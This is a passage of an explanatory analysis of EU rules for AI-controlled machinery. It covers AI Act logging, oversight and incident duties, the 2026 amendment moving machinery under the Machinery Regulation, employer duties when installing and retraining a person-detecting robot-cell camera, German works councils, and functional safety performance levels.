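The system must also record events automatically throughout its life. The European Commission's *Article 12* gives three purposes for these logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The last purpose makes the logs much more useful to an employer studying near misses than the Machinery Regulation's one-year record.

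Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs for at least six months, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. This applies only to logs under the provider's control, so the provider may have nothing to keep if the camera stores its logs on a server in the plant.

*Article 13*, in RGPD's online copy of the Act, requires a system's operation to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must be concise, complete, correct and clear, and must state the system's level of accuracy and the known circumstances that could make it dangerous. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If a system continues to learn after sale, the provider must also reduce the risk that the system's biased outputs become its new training data.

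The European Commission's *Article 17* lists 13 elements that a company's written quality management system must include, such as data management, test procedures, incident reporting and a statement of which managers and staff are responsible for what. A small firm can scale the system down as long as its AI still complies. An integrator that has always assessed its own machines may never have needed such a system.

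After the sale, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, following a written plan. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027. The provider must also report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to someone's health. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets these deadlines, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

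- 15 days in general.
- 10 days if someone has died.
- Two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. Retraining the floor camera's model the morning after an accident would clearly be such a change. The system's own learning could also affect the evaluation, so the provider needs a way to freeze the model.

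### Human oversight under Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks, especially those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. A provider therefore cannot sell an inaccurate detector and rely on a supervisor to compensate for its errors.

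The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For the floor camera, a built-in measure might be an alarm that sounds when dust covers the lens. The deployer might have a worker step into the monitored area at the start of each shift to check that the arm stops. The measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

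The people who oversee the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

- Understand what it can and cannot do, monitor it, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance.
- Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
- Interpret its output correctly.
- Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

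This list is better suited to an AI that makes recommendations than to one that protects people in real time. A supervisor has time to question a proposed maintenance date, but if the floor camera misses a worker, the arm may hit them before anyone else notices. Most of the useful oversight of such a camera happens before or after the dangerous moment, through tests, alarms about poor images and log reviews.

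The power to override also needs care. If the camera mistakes a stack of pallets for a person, a supervisor under pressure will want to restart the arm. A simple override button would let the supervisor switch off a safeguard, and one day someone will press it when a colleague really is there. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" allows a safer design, in which a person can always stop the arm when the camera detects nobody, but can restart it after an alarm only from a place with a clear view of the whole cell.

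Article 14 requires a way to stop the AI system, which is different from stopping the machine. If someone switches off the AI camera and the robot arm keeps moving at full speed, the AI system has stopped but left the machine in a dangerous state. The cell must therefore stop or slow the arm when the camera stops working. Even stopping the arm may be unsafe if the gripper drops a hot casting when it loses power. The camera's provider usually does not know what the arm carries, so the integrator has to define the safe state for the whole cell.

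The article requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but doesn't explicitly require the provider to show that they resist it. On a lenient reading, a sentence in the manual and a slide in a training course might be enough. On a stricter reading, the provider would need evidence that operators do catch errors, because the article's first paragraph requires oversight to be effective.

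There is no agreed way to produce that evidence. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective, when overseers recognise automation bias, or when they understand a system's limits well enough, and that compliance tests will probably be complex. A manufacturer can quickly show that a stop button works, but showing that a tired operator will press it at the right moment would require trials with people, and Article 14 sets no pass mark for such trials.

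### What the 2026 amendment did

Annex I of the AI Act divides product laws into two groups. For products under the laws in Section A, the high-risk requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. For products under the laws in Section B, such as those on cars and aircraft, the EU is to build the AI requirements into the product law itself. Machinery was in Section A until July 2026. The amendment moved it in four steps:

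1. It deleted the entry for machinery from Section A and added the Machinery Regulation to Section B.
2. It rewrote Article 2(2) of the Act, so that only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test environments called regulatory sandboxes, apply only once the product law has taken over the AI requirements.
3. It required the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation by delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028.
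4. It added Article 20(10) to the Machinery Regulation, which lets manufacturers rely on AI Act standards until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation.

The articles that still apply contain no design requirements for machines. Article 6(1) sets the classification test. Article 60a lets member states permit trials of high-risk AI in real conditions under a plan agreed with an authority. A camera maker could, for example, test its product in a working foundry before selling it. Articles 102 to 110 amend other EU laws, Article 111 covers systems already on the market, and Article 112 covers the Commission's reviews of the Act. EUROGIP notes that, in principle, a machine manufacturer will not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

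The delegated acts must reflect the "relevant" requirements of the Act's section on high-risk systems, which includes Articles 9 to 15, and those of Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73. They must also provide a level of protection consistent with the Act. This instruction is stronger than the one for aviation, where the Commission only has to take the AI requirements into account. The list leaves out Article 26, on deployers, so machinery law may come to require machines that people can oversee, but not require employers to assign anyone to oversee them.

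Some of the listed articles will be awkward to transfer because Annex III of the Machinery Regulation covers the design and construction of machines. A stop function or a log belongs there, but running a quality management system and reporting incidents after an accident are duties of a company. The Commission could still write these duties into the annex, or attach them to the technical file. Either way, it will have to decide how much detail "reflected" requires.

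Article 2(2) may also have unintended side effects. The amendment created a new Article 4a, which lets providers process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, when they need it to detect and correct bias. The maker of a person-detecting camera might need such data to check whether the camera works equally well for people with different skin colours or disabilities. But Article 2(2) does not include Article 4a among the articles that apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. On a literal reading, camera makers lose this permission once their product counts as high-risk, even though the law is meant to promote accurate detection.

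### A machine sold in mid-2027

If an integrator sells the robot cell in June 2027, the Machinery Regulation's existing rules apply in full, but the new AI requirements probably will not. The delegated acts could take effect earlier, but the amendment only requires them to do so by August 2028.

None of the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to the cell either. The classification test for AI in products takes effect on 2 August 2028, so in June 2027 the camera is not yet legally a high-risk system. The duty to report serious incidents has applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Article 73*, a page in the online edition of the Act published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. But that duty covers only high-risk systems, and Article 2(2) excludes machinery from it anyway.

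Some general rules of the AI Act do apply in 2027. The integrator and the employer must both take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, though since the amendment they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level. The Act's prohibitions also apply, and the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives one example: AI that detects employees' emotions at work, except for medical and safety reasons. The employer may therefore use a camera in the cell to detect people in the arm's path, but not to rate how cheerful they look.

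The integrator faces another problem if it sells an identical cell in September 2028. The amended Article 111(2) gives a grace period to products that stay in Section A. Once one unit of a type and model is lawfully on the market before the deadline, the provider can keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design.

Machinery may not get the same grace period. Article 111 still applies to it, but the grace period suspends only duties under the AI Act. The new duties for machines will come from the Machinery Regulation, and EU product law normally applies to each machine as it reaches the market. Unless the delegated acts include their own grace period, the cell sold in September 2028 would need to meet the new requirements, even though an identical one sold in June 2027 did not. A manufacturer planning a long production run should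 therefore design for the AI Act's requirements now.

### Standards and the timetable for the delegated acts

Parliament and Council have two months to object to a delegated act before it can take effect, and they can extend this by another two. To be certain of meeting the deadline of 2 August 2028, the Commission has to send them the text by the beginning of April 2028. The amendment does not guarantee manufacturers any minimum time between the final text and the date it applies, and a company that first sees the requirements in April could hardly collect new training data by August.

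The temporary presumption in Article 20(10) of the Machinery Regulation is meant to ease this. A manufacturer could start working with the AI Act's standards before the delegated acts are final, assuming that the two sets of requirements will be similar. The presumption can have little effect before August 2028, when AI in machinery first becomes "high-risk".

By October 2026, manufacturers had only the quality management standard, EN 18286, to work with. The British standards body BSI announced its publication on 24 July in *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). This standard too gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission cites it, as the law firm CMS explains in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. It covers the provider's procedures under Article 17. A camera maker that follows it may still not know how many missed detections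 are too many, because that depends on the standards for accuracy, data and risk management.

The amendment also instructs the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with both the AI Act and their product law. These should build on the harmonised standards under each law. For machinery, neither set is ready, so joint standards are unlikely to be ready before the requirements apply.

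### The dispute over the move

Parts of industry wanted a much larger change. *Q&A* (2026), from DIGITALEUROPE, an association of digital technology companies, defended a proposal to move all the laws in Section A, including those on medical devices and radio equipment, into Section B. It argued that makers of these products had to comply with both the AI Act's high-risk duties and their own sector's rules. The association has put the cost for a typical small firm at up to €600,000. It also accused opponents, including certifiers, civil society groups and trade unions, of spreading factual errors.

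The complaint about double assessment is partly right. A manufacturer whose product falls under Section A has to satisfy two laws with different definitions, and its notified body needs a designation under each. But the Act did not require two complete assessments. Article 43(3) makes the AI requirements part of the assessment that the product law already requires, and Articles 9 and 17 let companies combine the AI work with their existing risk and quality procedures.

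The €600,000 figure is also a poor measure of what the move saves. Machine manufacturers will still have to manage risks, check data, keep logs and design for oversight, because the delegated acts must reflect those duties. They save only the cost of duplication, such as parallel paperwork and conflicting definitions, which may be a small part of the total.

In the end, the legislators moved only machinery out of Section A. For the products that remain there, they told the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that set aside particular AI Act duties where the product law already gives equivalent protection.

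Trade unions objected that the move would leave workers with a gap of about two years, between the amendment's entry into force in July 2026 and the deadline for the new requirements. However, workers lose one year of protection compared with the original Act, under which the high-risk rules for AI in products would have started on 2 August 2027. The same one-year delay applies to products that stayed in Section A, because the amendment postponed the rules for all of them.

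The Machinery Regulation's own rules on learning machines apply from January 2027, so workers will have some legal protection in the meantime. But that Regulation has no equivalent of the AI Act's predefined test thresholds, detailed data rules, provision on automation bias or deadlines for reporting incidents.

The unions have a better argument about what happens if the Commission adopts the delegated acts late. The AI Act's requirements will apply automatically to medical devices on 2 August 2028, but Article 2(2) has already removed them for machinery, and nothing will replace them if the delegated acts are not in force on that day. The Commission has missed similar deadlines. Its guidelines on classifying high-risk AI were due by 2 February 2026, but it did not publish a draft until May. Its guidance on incident reports was due by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's *Commission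 issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced only a draft on 26 September.

The move also affects who vets the notified bodies that assess AI in machines. These bodies will need no designation under the AI Act, so it will be up to the national authorities that designate them under the Machinery Regulation to judge whether they know enough about machine learning. The change is visible in the amendment's list of codes for the kinds of AI a notified body may assess under the AI Act. The product codes start at 0102, for the second entry in Section A, because machinery used to be the first.

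## An employer who installs AI-controlled equipment

Suppose a metalworking company with 120 workers buys the robot cell in spring 2027. The integrator has built in the gripper model and the person-detecting camera, signed the declaration of conformity and affixed the CE marking. From then on, the company, as employer, has to do most of the legal work.

Two EU directives set most of the employer's duties. *Council Directive 89/391/EEC* (1989), known as the Framework Directive, covers every kind of risk at work. *Directive 2009/104/EC* (2009), on work equipment, adds rules for machines and tools. Neither mentions AI. OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia of workplace safety, explains that both take effect through national laws, which may be stricter than the directives but not weaker.

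### Before the purchase

The Framework Directive makes the employer responsible for workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work". Hiring outside safety experts does not remove that responsibility, and neither do the workers' own duties to take care. Member states may limit the employer's responsibility for unusual and unforeseeable events beyond the employer's control, or for exceptional events whose consequences could not have been avoided even with all due care. A failure to detect a person would rarely qualify, because anyone who buys a trained model can foresee that it will sometimes miss someone.

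The employer must assess the risks to its workers, and Article 6 expressly includes risks that come from the choice of equipment. The assessment therefore has to start before the company places the order. The directive on work equipment also requires the employer to consider the specific conditions and hazards of its workplace when it chooses a machine. In this plant, the air carries coolant mist from the milling machines, and workers crouch behind the bins. The safety manager should ask the integrator whether the camera's test images included mist and crouching workers, and how often the camera missed someone in those images. The best time to ask is before signing the contract, because the Machinery Regulation gives a buyer no right to see the technical file.

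Article 6 also lists general principles of prevention. The employer must avoid risks where it can, assess those it cannot avoid, combat risks at source, and give collective protection priority over individual protection. A fence protects everyone, including a visitor, while a radio tag that signals a worker's position to the arm protects only those wearing one. The employer must also adapt the work to the individual, with particular attention to monotonous tasks and work at a fixed pace. This applies to the cell if the arm's speed determines how fast someone has to swap bins.

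KAN (2026), a German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, argued for a similar order in its position on AI, with organisational and personal measures used only where design or technical measures cannot ensure safety. An employer who plans to have a worker watch the arm should therefore be able to explain why a fence or a different layout would not work.

The employer must consult workers or their representatives "in advance and in good time" about how new technology will affect their safety. A meeting held after the cell arrives is too late to influence which camera the company buys. Workers' safety representatives can propose measures, and workers can complain to the safety authority if they think the employer's measures are inadequate, but consultation does not give them a veto. In EU-OSHA's 2019 survey of European workplaces, only about a quarter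 of those using digital technologies had discussed the possible effects on workers' safety and health.

### Why the CE marking is not enough

Article 4 of the directive on work equipment requires the employer to use equipment that complies with applicable product law. This duty is "without prejudice to Article 3", which requires the equipment to be suitable for the work and safe for the workers who use it. The employer must therefore meet both requirements, and the CE marking is evidence only of compliance with product law.

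The same machine can meet one requirement and fail the other. Product law requires the cell to be safe when it is properly installed and maintained, and used as intended or in ways the integrator could foresee. If the company puts the cell 30 centimetres from a concrete pillar, the arm can crush someone against the pillar, even though the cell itself is unchanged. Annex II of the directive lists sufficient space between moving parts and their surroundings as an example of safe installation.

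The employer can build on the integrator's work, for example by starting its own assessment from the remaining risks listed in the instructions. It has to check whether the integrator's assumptions hold in its own plant, but it does not have to repeat the design calculations.

Article 5 of the European Union's Machinery Regulation allows national rules on these matters. A member state could require a daily test of every person-detecting camera, ban lone work near a learning robot, or insist that a trained supervisor be present when the arm restarts, all without changing the machine.

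Rules that affect the machine itself are harder to justify, because Article 4 prohibits member states from obstructing the sale or first use of compliant machines for reasons the Regulation already covers. For example, a state could not demand a second, national approval for every camera that uses machine learning. A rule requiring employers to wire an extra stop device into the safety controller would be less clear-cut. Article 5 rules out only alterations incompatible with the Regulation, and the employer could carry out any new conformity assessment the change required. But if the rule applied to every new cell, it would amount to a national design requirement and would probably conflict with Article 4.

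### Installing and running the cell

When the safety of equipment depends on its installation, a competent person must inspect it after installation and before first use. This applies to the camera because its height, angle and lighting determine what it can detect. The inspector might walk into the monitored area from every side, then repeat the test while crouching, while carrying a box and under night-shift lighting.

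Such a test can reveal a badly placed camera, but it provides little evidence of the model's overall reliability. If the inspector makes 100 test entries and the camera detects every one, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. The employer still depends on the maker's much larger tests.

The employer must also arrange periodic inspections if conditions in the plant could cause dangerous deterioration. Coolant film on the lens is an obvious example, but it is less clear whether a model "deteriorates" when only its surroundings change, such as when the company issues dark winter jackets that were rare in the training images. The Framework Directive largely resolves this doubt by requiring employers to adjust their safety measures as circumstances change.

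The employer must inform and train more people than the cell's operators. Under the directive on work equipment, the employer must tell workers about conditions of use, foreseeable abnormal situations and, where appropriate, lessons from experience. For the camera, this should include situations in which it is known to miss people. The employer must also make nearby workers aware of the dangers that affect them, even if they never use the cell. Whenever the employer introduces new technology or changes equipment, the Framework Directive requires adequate safety training during working hours and at no cost to the worker.

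Night cleaners from another company may face the greatest danger because they work in poor light and often bend down. The employer must give the cleaning company the relevant safety information and make sure the cleaners have actually received instructions.

The Framework Directive protects workers who respond to danger, although it has no rule on human oversight of automated equipment. Workers may leave a dangerous area when the danger is serious, imminent and unavoidable. If they can't reach their supervisor, they must be able to take appropriate steps to prevent harm, such as pressing the stop button. The employer may not penalise them for this unless they acted carelessly or negligently. A worker who stops the arm because it didn't slow down for a colleague is well protected, but one who stops production because the camera has been behaving oddly all week is less protected, since that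 danger may not be imminent.

The employer must keep the risk assessment, inspection results, and a list of accidents that left someone unfit for work for more than three working days. Safety representatives have a right to see the risk assessment and the accident list. Neither directive requires a record of near misses. If the camera fails to detect a worker who then jumps clear, the employer may have no record of the event, even though it is strong evidence that the safeguard does not work.

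### Retraining the camera

Four months after installation, coolant mist is stopping the arm dozens of times a shift. One of the company's engineers has collected 5,000 images from the plant and wants to retrain the camera's model. Whether this makes the company a manufacturer depends on the definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3(16) of the Machinery Regulation. The answer must be yes to each of four questions:

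1. Has someone changed the machine, physically or digitally, after its sale or first use?
2. Is the change one that the manufacturer neither foresaw nor planned?
3. Does it affect safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk?
4. Does it therefore require guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or extra measures to ensure stability or mechanical strength?

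Retraining is a digital change, but whether it was planned depends on what the integrator supplied. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), the signed text of the Machinery Regulation, explains in recital 32 that the manufacturer's risk assessment should cover software updates foreseen at the time of sale. If the integrator provided a retraining procedure, with a fixed set of test images and a pass mark, and the engineer follows it, the change is planned and the company does not become a manufacturer. A sentence in the manual allowing customers to retrain the model would be much weaker evidence, because it does not show that the integrator assessed the result.

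The integrator planned no changes, so the outcome depends on the third question. A detector of this kind typically gives each possible person a score and stops the arm when the score passes a threshold. The engineer could reduce false stops by raising the threshold, but the camera would then miss more people. Training the model to recognise mist may reduce false stops without causing it to miss more people. If tests on images kept out of the training, followed by test entries in the cell, support this, the risk has not increased and the retraining is not a substantial modification.

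A year later, the company wants the arm to keep its full speed when people walk along a painted line beside the cell, so the engineer retrains the model to ignore anyone on the far side of the line. The new version sometimes misjudges where a crouching person is, which makes the arm more likely to hit a worker at the edge of the cell. The company assesses the risk and concludes that the cell now needs a laser scanner along the line, and that someone must reprogram the safety controller to process its signal. All four answers are yes, so this retraining is a substantial modification. It would still be one if the company left out the scanner, because the definition depends on what the new risk requires.

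| Unplanned retraining | More risk? | What the risk requires | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera learns to recognise coolant mist and misses no more people | No | Nothing | No |
| Camera learns to ignore people beyond a line and misses some at the edge | Yes | A scanner connected to a modified safety controller | Yes |
| Camera misses more people, but a fixed fence is enough to protect them | Yes | A guard with no signal to process | Probably not |
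| Gripper model learns to swing castings faster, and the arm could now tip over | Yes | Stronger anchoring to the floor | Yes |

The third case shows how closely the definition is tied to physical hardware. The retraining made the camera worse, but adding a plain fence doesn't require anyone to alter the safety control system, because the fence sends no signal. A similar problem arises when the right remedy is to restore the old version of the model, which fixes the risk without adding a guard.

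The Commission's original proposal defined a substantial modification more broadly. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202* shows that it included any unforeseen change that might affect the machine's compliance with the essential requirements. Almost any retraining of a safety camera could affect compliance. The final Regulation still applies a similar test to importers and distributors who modify a product, but not to employers. Under Recital 26, a modification is substantial when it requires "new significant protective measures". This sounds wider than the definition in Article 3(16), but a recital cannot replace that definition.

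The AI Act has its own definition of substantial modification, which includes unplanned changes that affect compliance with its high-risk requirements. This definition would cover more retraining, but the article that makes anyone who carries out such a modification a provider does not apply to high-risk AI in machinery, and the Commission's mandate for the new machinery rules does not list that article.

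An employer that stays outside the Machinery Regulation's definition must still, under the directive on work equipment, keep its equipment compliant with the applicable product law throughout its working life. If retraining makes the camera too unreliable to meet the essential requirements, the employer has probably broken this rule without becoming a manufacturer. The directive also requires a competent person to inspect equipment after modification work that could make it unsafe, and the employer must keep the results. The company should therefore test and document even the harmless retraining for coolant mist.

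### When the employer becomes the manufacturer

After the second retraining, the company has the manufacturer's obligations under Article 18 of the Machinery Regulation. If the risk assessment demonstrates that the change affects the safety of only one machine in a larger production line, the obligations cover only that machine. According to recital 26, the company does not have to repeat tests or write new documents for the unaffected machines.

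The company must now do for the modified cell what the integrator did for the original, from the risk assessment to the declaration of conformity, which it makes on its sole responsibility. If the learned safety function counts as "self-evolving", the company must also go to a notified body. If it later finds that the modified cell does not comply, it must correct the problem and inform the authorities of any risk to people.

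The technical file may be the hardest part, because it must cover the data used to develop the camera's model. The company can describe its own 5,000 images but probably knows little about the millions the original maker may have used. The Regulation does not require that maker to help. Many employers in this position would do better to restore the old model or pay the integrator to do the retraining.

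When an employer uses a contractor, it may be unclear who "carries out" the modification. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* warns that several firms may each be responsible for their own part of a substantial modification, and that these responsibilities can be hard to separate. If a software firm retrains the model while a robotics firm installs the scanner, the employer needs one risk assessment for the whole cell. The contract should state which firm will sign the declaration.

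### Article 26 and the gap for machinery

*Article 26* of the AI Act requires employers who deploy high-risk AI to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If employers control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs and inform workers before using it at work.

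artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives 2 August 2028 as the starting date for high-risk AI in regulated products. An employer could easily conclude that the duties will cover its robot cell from then on. They will not. Article 26 is not among the few AI Act articles that the European Union's 2026 amendment left in force for high-risk AI in machinery, nor among those that the Commission must carry over into the Machinery Regulation. Read together, the two omissions leave employers with no specific duties as deployers of high-risk AI in machinery.

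Workplace safety law addresses some of the same issues. This comparison is an interpretation of the legal texts, and national laws may require more than the directives do.

| Duty in Article 26 | Nearest duty in the two directives | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions for use | Provide suitable equipment, instructions and training | Little |
| Assign competent people to oversee the system | Train workers and designate people for safety tasks | Nobody must have authority over the AI system |
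| Use relevant input data | Choose and install equipment to suit the workplace | Data used in operation or retraining |
| Monitor, and suspend use if the system presents a risk | Maintain and inspect equipment; do not ask workers to resume work in serious and imminent danger | Less urgent risks |
| Report risks and serious incidents to the provider and authorities | Report accidents to the authorities under national law | Telling the manufacturer |
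| Keep logs for at least six months | Keep inspection results and accident records | The system's own logs |
| Inform workers and their representatives | Inform, train and consult them | Nothing; the directives require more |

The first and last duties are well covered. Article 26 only requires employers to inform workers that they will be subject to a high-risk system, whereas the Framework Directive requires employers to consult workers during planning. BDA (2026), the German employers' federation, argued in February that the AI Act's duty to inform workers was unnecessary because EU and national labour law already covered it. This is largely right for safety equipment. But the federation also said that deployers would still have a duty to oversee high-risk AI, which stopped being true for machinery in July.

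The employer must already make sure that someone maintains, inspects and tests a camera that stops the arm by itself, so the gap in oversight is smaller than it looks. But the directives have no equivalent of "authority", meaning the overseer's power to take the system out of service without the production manager's agreement. An employer can easily write this into its own procedures, but an inspector who finds no such authority would have to rely on the general duty to protect workers.

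The most serious gap is in logs that the camera stores on a server in the employer's plant, because the AI Act's duty on providers to keep logs does not cover them. Article 26 would require the deployer of a high-risk medical device to keep such logs, but there may be no such duty on either company for the robot cell, and the employer could lawfully set the server to delete everything after a week.

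The European Trade Union Confederation describes the possible result in an article for Social Europe. An AI braking system on a forklift fails to recognise a worker, and the driver brakes just in time. Without a record, neither the driver nor a safety representative can find out whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The article concentrates on requirements for manufacturers, but even perfect ones would not help the driver if the employer deleted the log.

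The manufacturer will also need data from the plant to meet its upcoming duty to monitor the product after sale. Without Article 26, no AI rule requires the employer to report that the camera missed someone. A purchase contract can instead require the employer to report missed detections, the manufacturer to report faults found elsewhere, and both to preserve the logs after an incident.

Member states can also adopt rules that are more favourable to workers when employers use AI, under Article 2(11) of the AI Act (consolidated text from Osborne Clarke, 2026). A national duty to keep a safety camera's logs for six months would not change the machine, so it should also be compatible with the Machinery Regulation.

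### Training after the softened literacy duty

The softened AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the AI Act does not require employers to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The recitals justify the change by citing the burden on smaller firms.

This makes little difference to safety training at the robot cell. The Framework Directive still requires the employer to ensure that each worker receives "adequate" training for the job. Whatever the AI Act requires, a worker who clears jams needs to know that the camera may miss a crouching person. The employer could not rely on a general online course about AI in place of that training.

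On a literal reading, even the softened duty will stop applying to the camera in August 2028, when the camera legally becomes high-risk, because Article 4 is not among the few articles that apply to high-risk AI in machinery. Legislators probably did not intend this. The duty would still apply to other AI in the plant, such as a general-purpose assistant on a tablet.

### AI that manages workers

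Article 26 will apply in full to some other software in the same plant. Point 4 of the AI Act's Annex III covers AI that employers use to make certain decisions about staff, including systems that allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits and systems that monitor and evaluate their performance. From 2 December 2027, an employer who uses a high-risk system of this kind must assign competent overseers, keep the system's logs and inform workers before using it. The employer must also tell individuals if the system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

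A program that sends the next job to whichever worker is free would probably fall outside point 4 because it does not use personal behaviour or traits, but one that gives the most demanding cell to the workers with the fastest recorded times would fall within it. In the second case, the employer would have explicit AI Act duties for the software that assigns workers to the robot, but not for the camera that prevents the robot from hitting them.

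One argument for this difference is that employers have had detailed duties for machine safety for decades, while far fewer rules covered software that ranks staff. But the risks overlap. If the program keeps shortening the time allowed for clearing a jam, workers may start reaching into the cell before the arm has stopped. The Framework Directive requires the employer to include this pressure in its risk assessment, because the duty to protect workers covers the organisation of work as well as equipment.

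One system can also serve both purposes. Suppose the employer starts using the floor camera to measure how long each worker takes to swap a bin. The camera is still a safety component, but it now also monitors performance. After August 2028, the employer might argue that the exemption for high-risk AI in machinery covers the whole system. The better reading is that the exemption covers only the camera's role in the machine, so the separate duties for monitoring staff still apply, but the wording leaves this unclear. The employer can avoid the dispute by keeping safety footage out of performance reviews.

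More EU rules may follow. In December 2025, the European Parliament called for a law on algorithmic management, the use of software to direct or evaluate workers. The same month, the Commission began consulting unions and employers on a Quality Jobs Act, with algorithmic management among the topics. It planned to propose the act by the end of 2026.

### Equipment rules and works councils in Germany

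German law makes several of the employer's duties more explicit. Under the Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health (*Betriebssicherheitsverordnung*), which implements the directive on work equipment, an employer must carry out a risk assessment even if the equipment has a CE marking. The employer should begin that assessment before choosing and buying the equipment. An employer that changes equipment must also assess whether the change gives it a manufacturer's duties. A German employer that retrains the camera therefore has to consider whether the retraining is a substantial modification, even if it turns out not to be.

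Workers in a company with at least five permanent employees can also elect a works council, which represents all employees in a workplace. Under the Works Constitution Act (*Betriebsverfassungsgesetz*), the employer must inform the council in good time about plans to use AI in work processes and discuss the effects on employees with it. If the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, the law treats the help of an outside expert as necessary. The employer normally pays, but the two sides must still agree on the expert and the cost.

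The employer needs the council's agreement on some matters, including the introduction of technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this rule to any device capable of such monitoring. A floor camera that stores images of identifiable workers would normally qualify, even if the company bought it only for safety. The employer also needs the council's agreement on health and safety measures where the law leaves the employer a choice. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee makes a binding decision.

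These rights could fill much of the gap Article 26 leaves. A works agreement on the camera could require the company to keep the record of every stop and reported miss for a year, give safety representatives access after a near miss, and ban using the footage to assess workers' performance. It could also name who may take the camera out of service and require a test after each retraining. But a council exists only where employees have elected one, and many smaller companies have none.

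## A camera that must detect people: functional safety for machine learning

Forklift makers have started to sell trucks with cameras that use trained models to recognise people. In July, *Jungheinrich KI-Stapler* (Dobler, 2026) reported that the German manufacturer Jungheinrich would offer AI pedestrian detection on new trucks from the third quarter. Another manufacturer, Hyster, has a camera that detects pedestrians up to five metres away and warns the driver, according to Transport Journal.

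Suppose a forklift brakes by itself, rather than just warning the driver, whenever its camera detects someone in its path, and the factory relies on this to prevent collisions. The camera then performs a safety function, and its maker has to show how reliably it works. Functional safety is the engineering discipline for doing this. It deals with the part of a machine's safety that depends on control systems and other protective measures working correctly.

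### Performance levels and safety integrity levels

Engineers use three main standards for this. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in any industry, and IEC 62061 adapts it to machinery. Both grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). ISO 13849-1, an alternative for machinery that also covers hydraulic and pneumatic parts, uses performance levels (PL) from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that can stop the safety function from working when needed.

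| Performance level | Nearest SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in (continuous running) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | None | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 1 | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 | 1 in a million to 3 in a million | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 2 | 1 in ten million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in ten million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

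Under ISO 13849-1, the designer chooses the performance level (PL) by considering how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it, and whether they could avoid it. A forklift can kill, and people cross its path all day, but someone who sees it coming can often step aside, so the level is PL d. If people had no realistic chance to get out of the way, it would be PL e.

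The performance level (PL) applies to the whole chain from the camera to the brakes. The limit for PL d is one dangerous failure in a million hours, or ten in ten million. If the safety controller has one dangerous failure in ten million hours and the brakes have two, the total reaches the limit when the camera has seven.

### Broken parts and wrong designs

These failure rates were developed for hardware. A random hardware fault, such as a broken relay or memory chip, may happen at any moment, but engineers can measure the rate at which a large number of identical parts fail. A systematic failure has a definite cause in the design, the manufacturing or the operating procedures, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) explains that only changing one of these, or a similar factor, can eliminate it. If a programmer enters the braking distance in feet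 instead of metres, every truck with that software has the same error, and replacing the circuit board won't fix it.

The two standard remedies for random faults are redundancy, such as two separate circuits that can each apply the brakes, and diagnostics, in which the system tests itself and stops the truck when it finds a fault. If a single circuit has one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and diagnostics catch 90% of those failures in time, the rate of undetected dangerous failures falls to one in a million hours. ISO 13849-1 sorts designs into categories on this basis. In Category 2, the system tests a single channel at intervals, while in Category 3 no single fault may disable the safety function.

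A low failure rate is not enough for a high performance level (PL). A certificate from TÜV Italia, a testing company, for a safety sensor system sold by Leuze lists about five dangerous failures per billion hours for additional functions such as muting, which temporarily suspends protection. That rate alone would satisfy PL e, but TÜV Italia certified these functions to PL d because the level also depends on the system's structure and on how the maker has guarded against systematic errors.

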